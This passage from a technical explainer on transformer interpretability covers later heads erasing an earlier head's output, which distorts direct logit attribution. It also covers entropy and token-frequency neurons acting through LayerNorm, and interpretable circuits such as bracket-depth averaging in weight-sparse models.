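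In the middle half of cases, the six heads removed between 70 and 113 per cent of what L0H2 had written, so at least a quarter of the time they subtracted more than it had written. The researchers' first write-up, *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, attributes most of this variation to the position in the text rather than to the text itself.

A negative ratio doesn't prove that the six heads are responding to L0H2, since they might write in that direction regardless. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only where the layer 2 heads compute their value vectors. The heads still attended to the same tokens, and every other part of the model still received L0H2's output. The change raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91 and moved the six heads' own ratios close to zero. This is strong causal evidence that the heads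 remove L0H2's output because they read it. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in the altered run, which suggests that later components also erase some of the output.

### Credit for a contribution that later heads cancel

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate measures the preference for "bottom" over "top". Direct logit attribution, which ignores later layers, gives the writer a score of +2, although the eraser removes 1.8 of that. The eraser's score is −2.3, which combines −1.8 from erasing with −0.5 from its other function.

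The same mixing occurs in GELU-4L. In their first write-up, the researchers compared the direct contributions of L0H2 and the six erasing heads to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, at about 30,000 positions. The correlation was only −0.159, possibly because the erasing heads also do many other things. In the later paper, Janiak and colleagues isolated the erasure by running the six heads with and without L0H2's output and taking the difference. The correlation was then −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

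The stronger correlation shows that the erasure is large enough to distort attribution, but it is not independent evidence of erasure, because the calculation keeps only the part of the six heads' output that comes from L0H2. The 61 per cent is lower than the 90.7 per cent above because it measures the effect on two particular tokens rather than removal along L0H2's own direction.

The researchers then built prompts designed to make the method give misleading results. They picked four tokens, including "bottom", "State" and "Church", whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's usual output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and direct logit attribution shows L0H2 favouring "bottom".

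L0H2's apparent preference for "bottom" does not show that the head helps the model complete the contrast. When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times, the apparent preference stayed about the same. When they did this to the four other heads with the highest scores on each prompt, those scores changed drastically.

The replacement test shows that L0H2 doesn't use the prompt to choose the word. The test alone doesn't rule out an effect on the output, because a head that pushed constantly toward "bottom" would also pass it. The erasure measurements provide the evidence that most of the push never reaches the output. On these four prompts, the researchers measured only direct contributions, not how much the model's preference would change without L0H2.

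They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push toward one word helps on some prompts and hurts on others. They also recommend checking attribution with activation patching, which includes effects through later layers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified 45 components with notable direct effects in the large language model Chinchilla, then patched each one to measure its total effect.

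Cancellation can also hide important components. *AtP* (2024) examines a fast approximation to activation patching that sometimes misses them. In two of the most serious misses, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times the total effects, so the effects through later layers must have cancelled most of them. The approximation has to estimate both large, opposing effects accurately to get their small sum right.

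Opposing contributions are also common in models other than GELU-4L. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions that neurons and attention channels (the separate dimensions of a head's output) make for and against the predicted token. Across 18 models, the total against the token was a median of seven times the net contribution, and in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture it was twenty times. Erasure may explain only a little of this opposition, since components can oppose each other without one having read the other's output.

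### Is it memory management?

Janiak and colleagues demonstrated the first and third steps of their definition, writing and removal. They did not test the second, so no experiment shows which components use L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it, or what for. In their first write-up, they say that the head's function is unclear but that it resembles heads that carry information about position. They also leave open whether later components use the space that the erasure frees, as the memory explanation predicts.

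The evidence is mixed on whether space in the residual stream is scarce. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) describes an architecture that can widen the stream without adding parameters or computation per example. Widening it made training more efficient in both data and computing power, so the usual width seems to limit models. However, Oskin found that the variation in the stream of his GPT-2-sized model was concentrated in about 175 of its 768 dimensions, and these were much the same at every depth. That leaves plenty of room, although a direction with little variation can still carry important information.

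*Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* describes a more direct test. Its author trained small transformers on a task in which information about a coin stops being useful partway through. Narrowing the stream didn't by itself make the model drop that information, though the author had expected it to. This is likely because attention can recover the information from earlier tokens when needed, even if it has been removed from the stream at one position.

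A model can also leave old content in place and write new content at a larger scale, so that the old content becomes a smaller share of the stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, a 2023 post, points out that this is easier than exact cancellation, because LayerNorm rescales the stream before any component reads it, which leaves the component with no direct measure of how much to subtract. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers it becomes nearly five times as long, so a vector that no later layer changes shrinks to about a fifth of its original share.

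The post reports that the stream unexpectedly gets shorter in some of EleutherAI's models, which fading can't explain. It suggests that a model might partly delete content after all if it can predict the LayerNorm scale, and that this should be easiest where the stream is nearly the same for every text, as it is at the first token. L0H2 would fit, since its output seems to depend far more on position than on the text's content.

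### Removal in other models

The best evidence from other models mostly concerns MLPs rather than heads. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of these models, they found neurons that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "school", "School" and "schools". As one would expect, these neurons raise the scores of words that might come next, like "district", but more than 80 per cent of them also lower the score of the word that activated them.

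Removing the current word from the residual stream makes sense for a model that has to turn a representation of that word into a prediction of the next one. It also avoids the problem of unpredictable content, because a neuron that responds only to "school" can have the vector to subtract built into its output weights. But Voita and colleagues inferred the removal from those weights and did not measure whether the word disappears from the stream, whereas Janiak and colleagues did measure the removal of L0H2's output.

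*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) followed up the hint about opposing weights by comparing each neuron's input and output weights in 12 newer models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to write more of what they detect. In the last few layers, the typical neuron writes slightly against what it detects, and a small group does so strongly. GPT-2 has the opposite arrangement, with the neurons that write against their input mostly in earlier layers.

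An example from Gerstner and Schütze shows why opposing weights are weak evidence of erasure. A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B appears from its weights to remove the prediction "again". On actual text, it sometimes strengthens a faint prediction of "again" instead, because its activation function gives small negative values for some inputs. Gerstner and Schütze have not yet tested the effect of ablating such neurons.

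In larger models, the massive activations that help create attention sinks go through a clearer cycle of writing and removal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early blocks (each an attention layer or an MLP) write enormous values at a few tokens. These values persist through most of the network until one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the cycle starts at block 4 of 64 and ends at block 62.

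Removing the huge values this late frees hardly any space for later layers, so the purpose may be to keep them out of the final prediction. Like L0H2's output, these values hardly depend on the text, which makes them easy to cancel. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) suggests that the layers in between don't cancel them because those layers' query, key, value and MLP input matrices barely respond to the affected entries, and a component has to read a value to cancel it. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the key matrices do read the large entries.

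Some models leave an attention layer's output in the residual stream after it is no longer needed. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) analyses two-layer transformers that sort lists of numbers. In the models that sort in two stages, deleting the first attention layer's output from the stream once the first MLP had read it did not change the answer. The later layers had no direct use for that output, but leaving it in place did no harm.

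Oskin's measurements suggest that content written early in the residual stream often loses its original direction even when no head is dedicated to erasing it. He added a vector to the stream of his 12-layer model at various depths and compared its direction with that of the resulting change at the end. The cosine similarity was only 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2, but between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11. Depth mattered far more than the kind of vector, and even random directions that no component had learned to use followed the pattern. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the model's general reaction to the added vector, which outweighs the vector itself, rather than from heads that cancel it as the six in GELU-4L do.

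## Neurons that change the model's confidence but not its answer

Direct logit attribution can attribute an effect to a head even when later heads erase it. It can also miss an effect entirely, as with a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but what they add to the residual stream barely changes any token's logit. Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after them, so it isn't obvious what else they could affect.

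These neurons are probably useful, because models of this kind train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A weight normally stays large only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

These neurons make the model less sure of its answer by shrinking all the scores together through LayerNorm, rather than by raising the scores of the alternatives, which is what an observer would probably guess.

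### Shrinking every logit at once

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the stream, in directions that the unembedding almost ignores.
2. The stream gets longer, but the part of it that determines the logits stays the same.
3. The final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by its standard deviation, which grows with its length, so the part that determines the logits shrinks.
4. All the logits shrink by the same factor (apart from a fixed bias).

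Suppose the stream has length $s$ and the neuron adds a vector of length $n$ at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$, so LayerNorm multiplies the logits by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(n/s)^2}}.$$

Adding a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream lowers the logits by only 0.5 per cent. Halving the logits takes a vector 1.73 times as long as the stream, which helps to explain the neurons' large weights.

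The table shows what halving does when there are three possible tokens. The loss, $-\ln p$, is the training penalty if that token comes next.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss | Halved logit | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The order stays the same, so A is still the model's answer, but the model is less confident in it. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and is zero when one token has all of it. Here it rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons because they change the entropy.

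### How researchers found them

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across training runs. They also examined neurons with large weights, most of which were uninteresting. But one last-layer neuron in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th-largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons and the most even effect on the logits. Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces.

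Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at increasingly high values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As its value increased, LayerNorm's scale and the entropy of the predictions rose, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They compare this effect to raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number when a model generates text.

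A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886) and made the model more confident. This can work only if the stream already has a component along that direction that the neuron can cancel. Otherwise, adding a vector with either sign would increase the stream's norm.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that forcing a neuron to take high values doesn't show that the model uses it to handle uncertainty. In some cases, raising the neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

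### Separating the two routes

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested what the neurons do at the values they normally take. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with LayerNorm running normally, which gives the total effect, and once with its scale frozen, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that goes through LayerNorm is then

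$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. This is strong evidence that entropy neurons act through LayerNorm. Because the measure uses absolute changes, it doesn't show whether the neurons make predictions better or worse.

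The researchers then looked for directions that barely affect the logits. The unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and its singular value decomposition gives 768 perpendicular directions, with a number measuring how strongly each one affects the logits. These numbers drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that, which form the unembedding's near-null space.

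Dropout may be one reason such a space exists. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. In the version with dropout, the unembedding responded more weakly overall, and the difference between the two versions was largest for about the ten weakest directions.

Entropy neurons also appear in larger models. The LayerNorm route accounts for about 80 per cent of their effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models tested.

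*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) provides separate evidence from Gemma 2 2B, based on directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. Removing one direction that lies largely in the near-null space lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the LayerNorm scale was frozen. Removing some other such directions barely changed the entropy, so this space probably has other uses too. It may carry the signal that creates attention sinks.

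### Token frequency neurons

An entropy neuron makes the model's next-token probabilities more equal. When the model has little information about the next token, the frequency of each token in the training text is a better guess than equal probabilities, because a word like "the" is far more common than "walrus".

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that move the predictions toward or away from the token frequencies in the training data. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, so they don't need LayerNorm. Unlike entropy neurons, they can easily change the answer if the leading tokens differ in frequency.

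To identify them, the researchers ablated each neuron and then restored only the part of the logits that follows token frequency. If this undid much of the change in loss, the neuron affected the loss through that part of the logits. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M (23.417) brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues had expected it to promote them. Their explanation is that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so matching the frequencies requires lowering those tokens' probabilities.

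Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding that encodes token frequencies, in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. If $\lambda$ measures how much of this direction the final stream contains, the probability of a token $w$ is approximately

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ comes from the rest of the stream. At $\lambda = 1$ the frequencies count in full, at 0 they don't count, and below 0 the model suppresses common tokens.

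In Llama models, $\lambda$ fell over the course of a Wikipedia article. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the article's tokens, and jumped when they switched to a different article partway through. The models' reliance on token frequency therefore seems to depend on how informative the text is, not just on its length.

Liu and colleagues argue that a token frequency neuron affects this reliance exactly to the extent that it writes along their direction. That is too strong, because the unembedding doesn't preserve right angles, so a vector at right angles to the direction can still raise the logits of common tokens on average. But the direction does affect what a model writes. On one maths problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma and left the birthday boy out of its count. With $\lambda$ reduced, it wrote "invited, plus Aku" instead and got the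 right answer.

The same change raised this model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 87.7 to 89.4 per cent. But the researchers picked the best strength for the change after seeing the results, and even then only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly.

### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues also studied when entropy neurons become active. They gave GPT-2 small a 100-token passage of web text followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with its induction heads. On the copy, the model became much more confident, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

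The most important neuron was 11.2378. When the researchers stopped its activation from rising above its average for the first copy of a repeated sequence, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron had therefore been lowering the model's confidence. Entropy was already low in the second copy, so even a 70 per cent drop was small in absolute terms. For six-token phrases that repeat in ordinary web text, the largest drop was 20 per cent.

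To find out what activates the neuron, the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, which effectively turns the head off. The neuron's activation fell from about 9 to 4. They then replaced the head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes information about which token to copy but keeps any general sign that the text is repeating. This time the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to repetition in general.

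The full circuit is still unclear. Adding the same average output during the first copy barely activated the neurons, so the signal from the induction heads isn't enough by itself. It also seems to reach most of the entropy neurons through other components, including the MLPs in layers 8 to 10.

Neuron 11.2870 is active mainly at the start of a repetition. Lower confidence makes sense there because a second "Mr." in a text about Mr. Smith might introduce someone else.

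### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. In each LayerNorm, they replaced the stream's standard deviation with a fixed number, so the stream's length no longer affected the scaling. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and kept training the model so it could adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

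The same three neurons stood out as the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after this change. The researchers replaced their activations with averages in three versions of the model:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in entropy | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Down by over 3% | 0.1% |
| Retrained with LayerNorm | Down by less | Smaller |
| Retrained without LayerNorm | None | None |

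This confirms that the neurons work through LayerNorm, though the result was partly guaranteed. A last-layer neuron can affect the output only through the logits directly or through LayerNorm's scale, so with the scale fixed, a neuron that writes into the near-null space has almost no effect. The middle row also shows that the extra training weakened the neurons by itself, so comparing only the first and last rows would exaggerate the effect of removing LayerNorm.

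After 500 steps of retraining, the neurons still had large weights and still wrote mostly into the near-null space, even though this no longer had any effect. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the neurons are doing anything, which freezing the scale in the original model could not have shown.

GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, about 12 per cent, compared with just over 3 per cent from ablating the three neurons in the original model. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three neurons in the retrained model *with* LayerNorm lowered its entropy to the same level as in the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 2 per cent. Losing these neurons therefore doesn't fully explain how the models changed. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons changed the model's confidence in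 the opposite direction.

Baroni and colleagues also measured how much LayerNorm distorts direct logit attribution. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, they compared attribution using a frozen scale with the effect of subtracting the head's output. The two differed by 49 per cent of that effect's average size. Without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

### Does the model regulate its confidence?

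There is good evidence that entropy neurons change how widely a model spreads its probabilities. But they regulate its confidence only if they are more active when the model would otherwise be too confident.

Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 11.2378 as a hedge, because it slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 small is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and reduces the loss. But shrinking the logits always has these effects, so a neuron that activated at random would produce the same pattern. In the three-token table, shrinking them raises the loss by 0.26 if A comes next and lowers it by 1.74 if C does.

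The ablations in GPT-2 Medium are better evidence, because mean ablation removes only the variation in a neuron's activity from token to token. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating each of the three neurons this way increased the loss, but the combined change was only 0.1 per cent, so the timing of their activity helps only slightly.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of confidence, as Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge. After "My favourite colour is", a good model should spread its probability over many words, so high entropy there doesn't mean that the model is likely to be making a mistake.

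The label also fits token frequency neurons poorly. Neuron 23.417 makes Pythia-410M less confident on ordinary text but more confident on repeated text, probably because suppressing common tokens weakens the top candidate when it is common and the other candidates when it is rare. "Suppresses common tokens" therefore describes the neuron better than "lowers confidence". *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) raises the possibility that entropy neurons also have a more specific role, regulating copying from the context, since induction heads affect them.

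It is unclear how much these neurons affect chat models' confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which is known to change their confidence. The entropy neurons were largely the same before and after, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that they can't explain the change in confidence. This doesn't quite follow, because the same neurons could be active at different times after training. The models without LayerNorm show how much a neuron's effect can change while its weights stay similar.

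These findings don't explain how a chatbot arrives at the number when it says that it is 90 per cent sure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats that as a separate question, because a model could compute the number from something other than its next-token probabilities.

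## Judging bracket depth by an average over the text

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. A neuron in GPT-2 small reads all 768 numbers in the residual stream and writes to all 768, so describing one neuron completely means explaining more than 1,500 connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace.

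One of these models has to predict whether a list in Python code ends with one closing bracket or two. It does this by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far. A programmer would instead keep a counter, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Because the researchers knew the model used an average, they could predict inputs that would make it fail.

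### Forcing most weights to zero

The models follow GPT-2's general design and were trained on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number of weights kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of dimensions of the residual stream, so each connection is more likely to have a recognisable meaning.

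Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size gave simpler circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits simpler and the predictions better.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to predict "in" after the start of a "for" loop but a colon in a "while" loop. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average over the training text. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

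A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string with the right quote

Python accepts single or double quotes around a string, but the closing quote must match the opening one. The obvious method is to look up the opening quote and repeat its type. The sparse model does exactly this, with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

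1. The first MLP turns the opening quote into two signals. One is positive for either type of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key, which makes it attend to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second signal, which raises the logit of the matching quote.

The query in step 2 seems to be nearly the same for every token. Replacing it with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output.

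Even this circuit isn't isolated from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and 32 of them have no role in this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### An average instead of a counter

In the bracket task, a flat list opens with one square bracket and a nested list with two, and the model must predict a single or a double closing bracket. According to OpenAI's code repository, *circuit sparsity*, the bracket circuit comes from a model with 475 million parameters and the quote circuit from one with 118 million. Both totals include parameters that are zero.

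The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three dimensions of the stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 has queries close to zero, so every earlier token gets nearly the same score and therefore the same attention weight. The head's output is the average of the bracket signal over the text.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

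Let $b_j$ be 1 if token $j$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. At position $i$, the head in layer 2 then computes something proportional to

$$m_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} b_j.$$

To count brackets, the circuit would need the sum without the division by $i$. A softmax head can't compute this sum directly, because its attention weights add up to one. The model could recover the count by multiplying the average by the length of the text, but the circuit has no such step. Gao and colleagues call the result "nesting depth", but it is the density of opening brackets.

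The threshold in step 3 depends on an attention sink, here a fixed score in the softmax that belongs to no token and adds nothing to the output. The average sets the head's query. If every token's score is $s$ and the sink's score is $\sigma$, the share of attention that goes to the text is

$$\frac{i\,e^{s}}{i\,e^{s} + e^{\sigma}}.$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 17 and that $s$ is 100 times the average. A text of ten tokens then gets less than 1 per cent of the attention if the average is 0.1 and more than 99 per cent if it is 0.2. Because of the exponentials, a small difference in the average makes the split of attention nearly all-or-nothing.

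### Predicting failures from the mechanism

Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.1 over twenty, the same as one bracket over ten. The table uses invented texts and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
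| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment containing a bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues tested for the failures in the last two rows and found both. The unpruned model stopped closing nested lists correctly when the lists were long enough. They tried lists of up to about 70 elements, and the errors followed the decline in the averaged signal. When they put a comment ending in a stray opening bracket before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

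Gao and colleagues report that the long-list failure also affects small dense models that predict Python about as well as the sparse one. They make no such claim about large commercial models or about the stray bracket.

The long-list failure is more informative than the stray-bracket failure. A simple counter that didn't distinguish code from comments would also make a mistake with a stray bracket in a comment, but it would not miscount because a list was long. The dense models' errors on long lists are therefore some evidence that they average too, though long lists could be harder for other reasons, such as being rare in the training text.

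The formula implies further failures. One bracket in five tokens also averages 0.2, so the model should mistake a very short flat list at the start of a text for a nested one. The circuit as described also has no signal for closing brackets, so earlier lists that have already closed should raise the average unless another part of the model corrects for this. Testing these cases in both sparse and dense models would show how well averaging explains their behavior.

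The explanation simplifies the model. The diagram of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 59 other channels and neurons, with 1,217 more edges, because they seemed redundant. For example, attention in layer 3 strengthens the average that layer 2 writes. To check that it did little else, they replaced its contribution with a scaled copy of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution entirely, so the copy accounts for most but not all of what layer 3 adds.

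### Storing a variable's name on its value

The same model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. A later "current" should be followed by `.add` if the code first assigned `set()` to it, and by `+=` if the code assigned an empty string.

The model tracks a variable's type with two attention heads, rather than the table of variables and types a programmer might imagine. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token for the initial value, which is `set()` or the empty string. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to a token labelled with that name and copies the type from it.

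This closely resembles how induction heads work, so it is less surprising than the bracket average. Gao and colleagues are also more cautious about it, describing their explanation as partial. They inferred the two steps by inspecting the circuit. The variable has the same name in every example, so the task doesn't show whether the circuit works for other names.

### Does sparse training change what a model learns?

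A sparse model, with only one weight in 1,000 nonzero, might use methods that a dense model would never learn. Besides the long-list result, Gao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. First, sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can predict the same tokens poorly and still use different methods.

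The second comes from training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between their internal values at every layer. The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its single-quote value and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, whose probability of a single quote rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect in another task, about whether a line of code ends in a colon.

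This shows that the dense model represents the type of quote in a form that the bridge can find. A sparse model trained by itself might not learn the dense model's method, because the training here pushed the two models to match. The researchers didn't report using bridges on the bracket task.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) suggests that sparsity alone doesn't make circuits simpler. The study removed weights from a vision transformer after training. In one test, circuits in the dense model contained 19.8 per cent of its nodes, and removing 70 per cent of the weights raised that share by about one percentage point. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, so their models could adapt to it. The studies also differ in the type of model and how many weights they removed, so timing may not be the only reason for their different results.

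### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

Pruning shows that a few nodes can do a task when everything else is fixed at its average, but the full model may do the task in another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method, mean ablation, is an imperfect test, and their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one called causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, a researcher swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent and gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values they take on other text. The explanation passes if no such change harms performance.

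They defend mean ablation by arguing that disturbing the rest of the model should usually make a circuit look worse. They also point out that mean ablation finds parts of a circuit that activation patching can miss, such as heads that copy a variable name that appears in both texts.

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that pruning can nevertheless produce misleading circuits. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

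In another test, Drori pruned one model 100 times for a task with two names, using only sentences in which the names had different genders. The full model got 81 per cent of sentences with two names of the same gender right, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong. They had apparently learned to use the wrong name, which works when the genders differ.

Part of the problem is the same LayerNorm rescaling that contributes to self-repair. In a pruned model, this rescaling can give the few remaining nodes a much larger effect than they have in the full model. Freezing the LayerNorm scale led to much larger circuits.

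In one of Drori's examples, a head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the pruned circuit. The bracket average also depends on even attention, so pruning might have created it there too. The long-list test is the best evidence against this, because the predicted failure occurred in the unpruned model and followed the decline of the averaged signal.

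Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method, not sparse training. It may also apply less to the original circuits, because Drori mostly replaced pruned values with zeros and says averages might have given more faithful results.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed, rather than choosing a task. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a speech verb". The rule counted as an explanation only if it predicted where in new text the weight mattered and covered no more than half of all positions.

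| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on pruning. But 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. The rules also explain when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

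### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar capability. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. They suggest training sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms to look for elsewhere, or training them only on a narrow kind of behaviour that matters for safety. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe the computing requirements as high and say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

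*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses a form of sparsity that takes less compute. It leaves the weights dense but allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. In a five-layer model trained on children's stories, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas the bracket circuit covers a whole task.

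Three methods start from a finished dense model:

- Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further so that their heads connect fewer tokens, without making their predictions worse.
- Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained a small set of added weights to concentrate one behaviour in fewer connections. Across four tasks and eight models, the circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than those a standard search found in the unaltered models.
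- Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated a model's weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a separate sparse model. They applied this to GPT-2 and to Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

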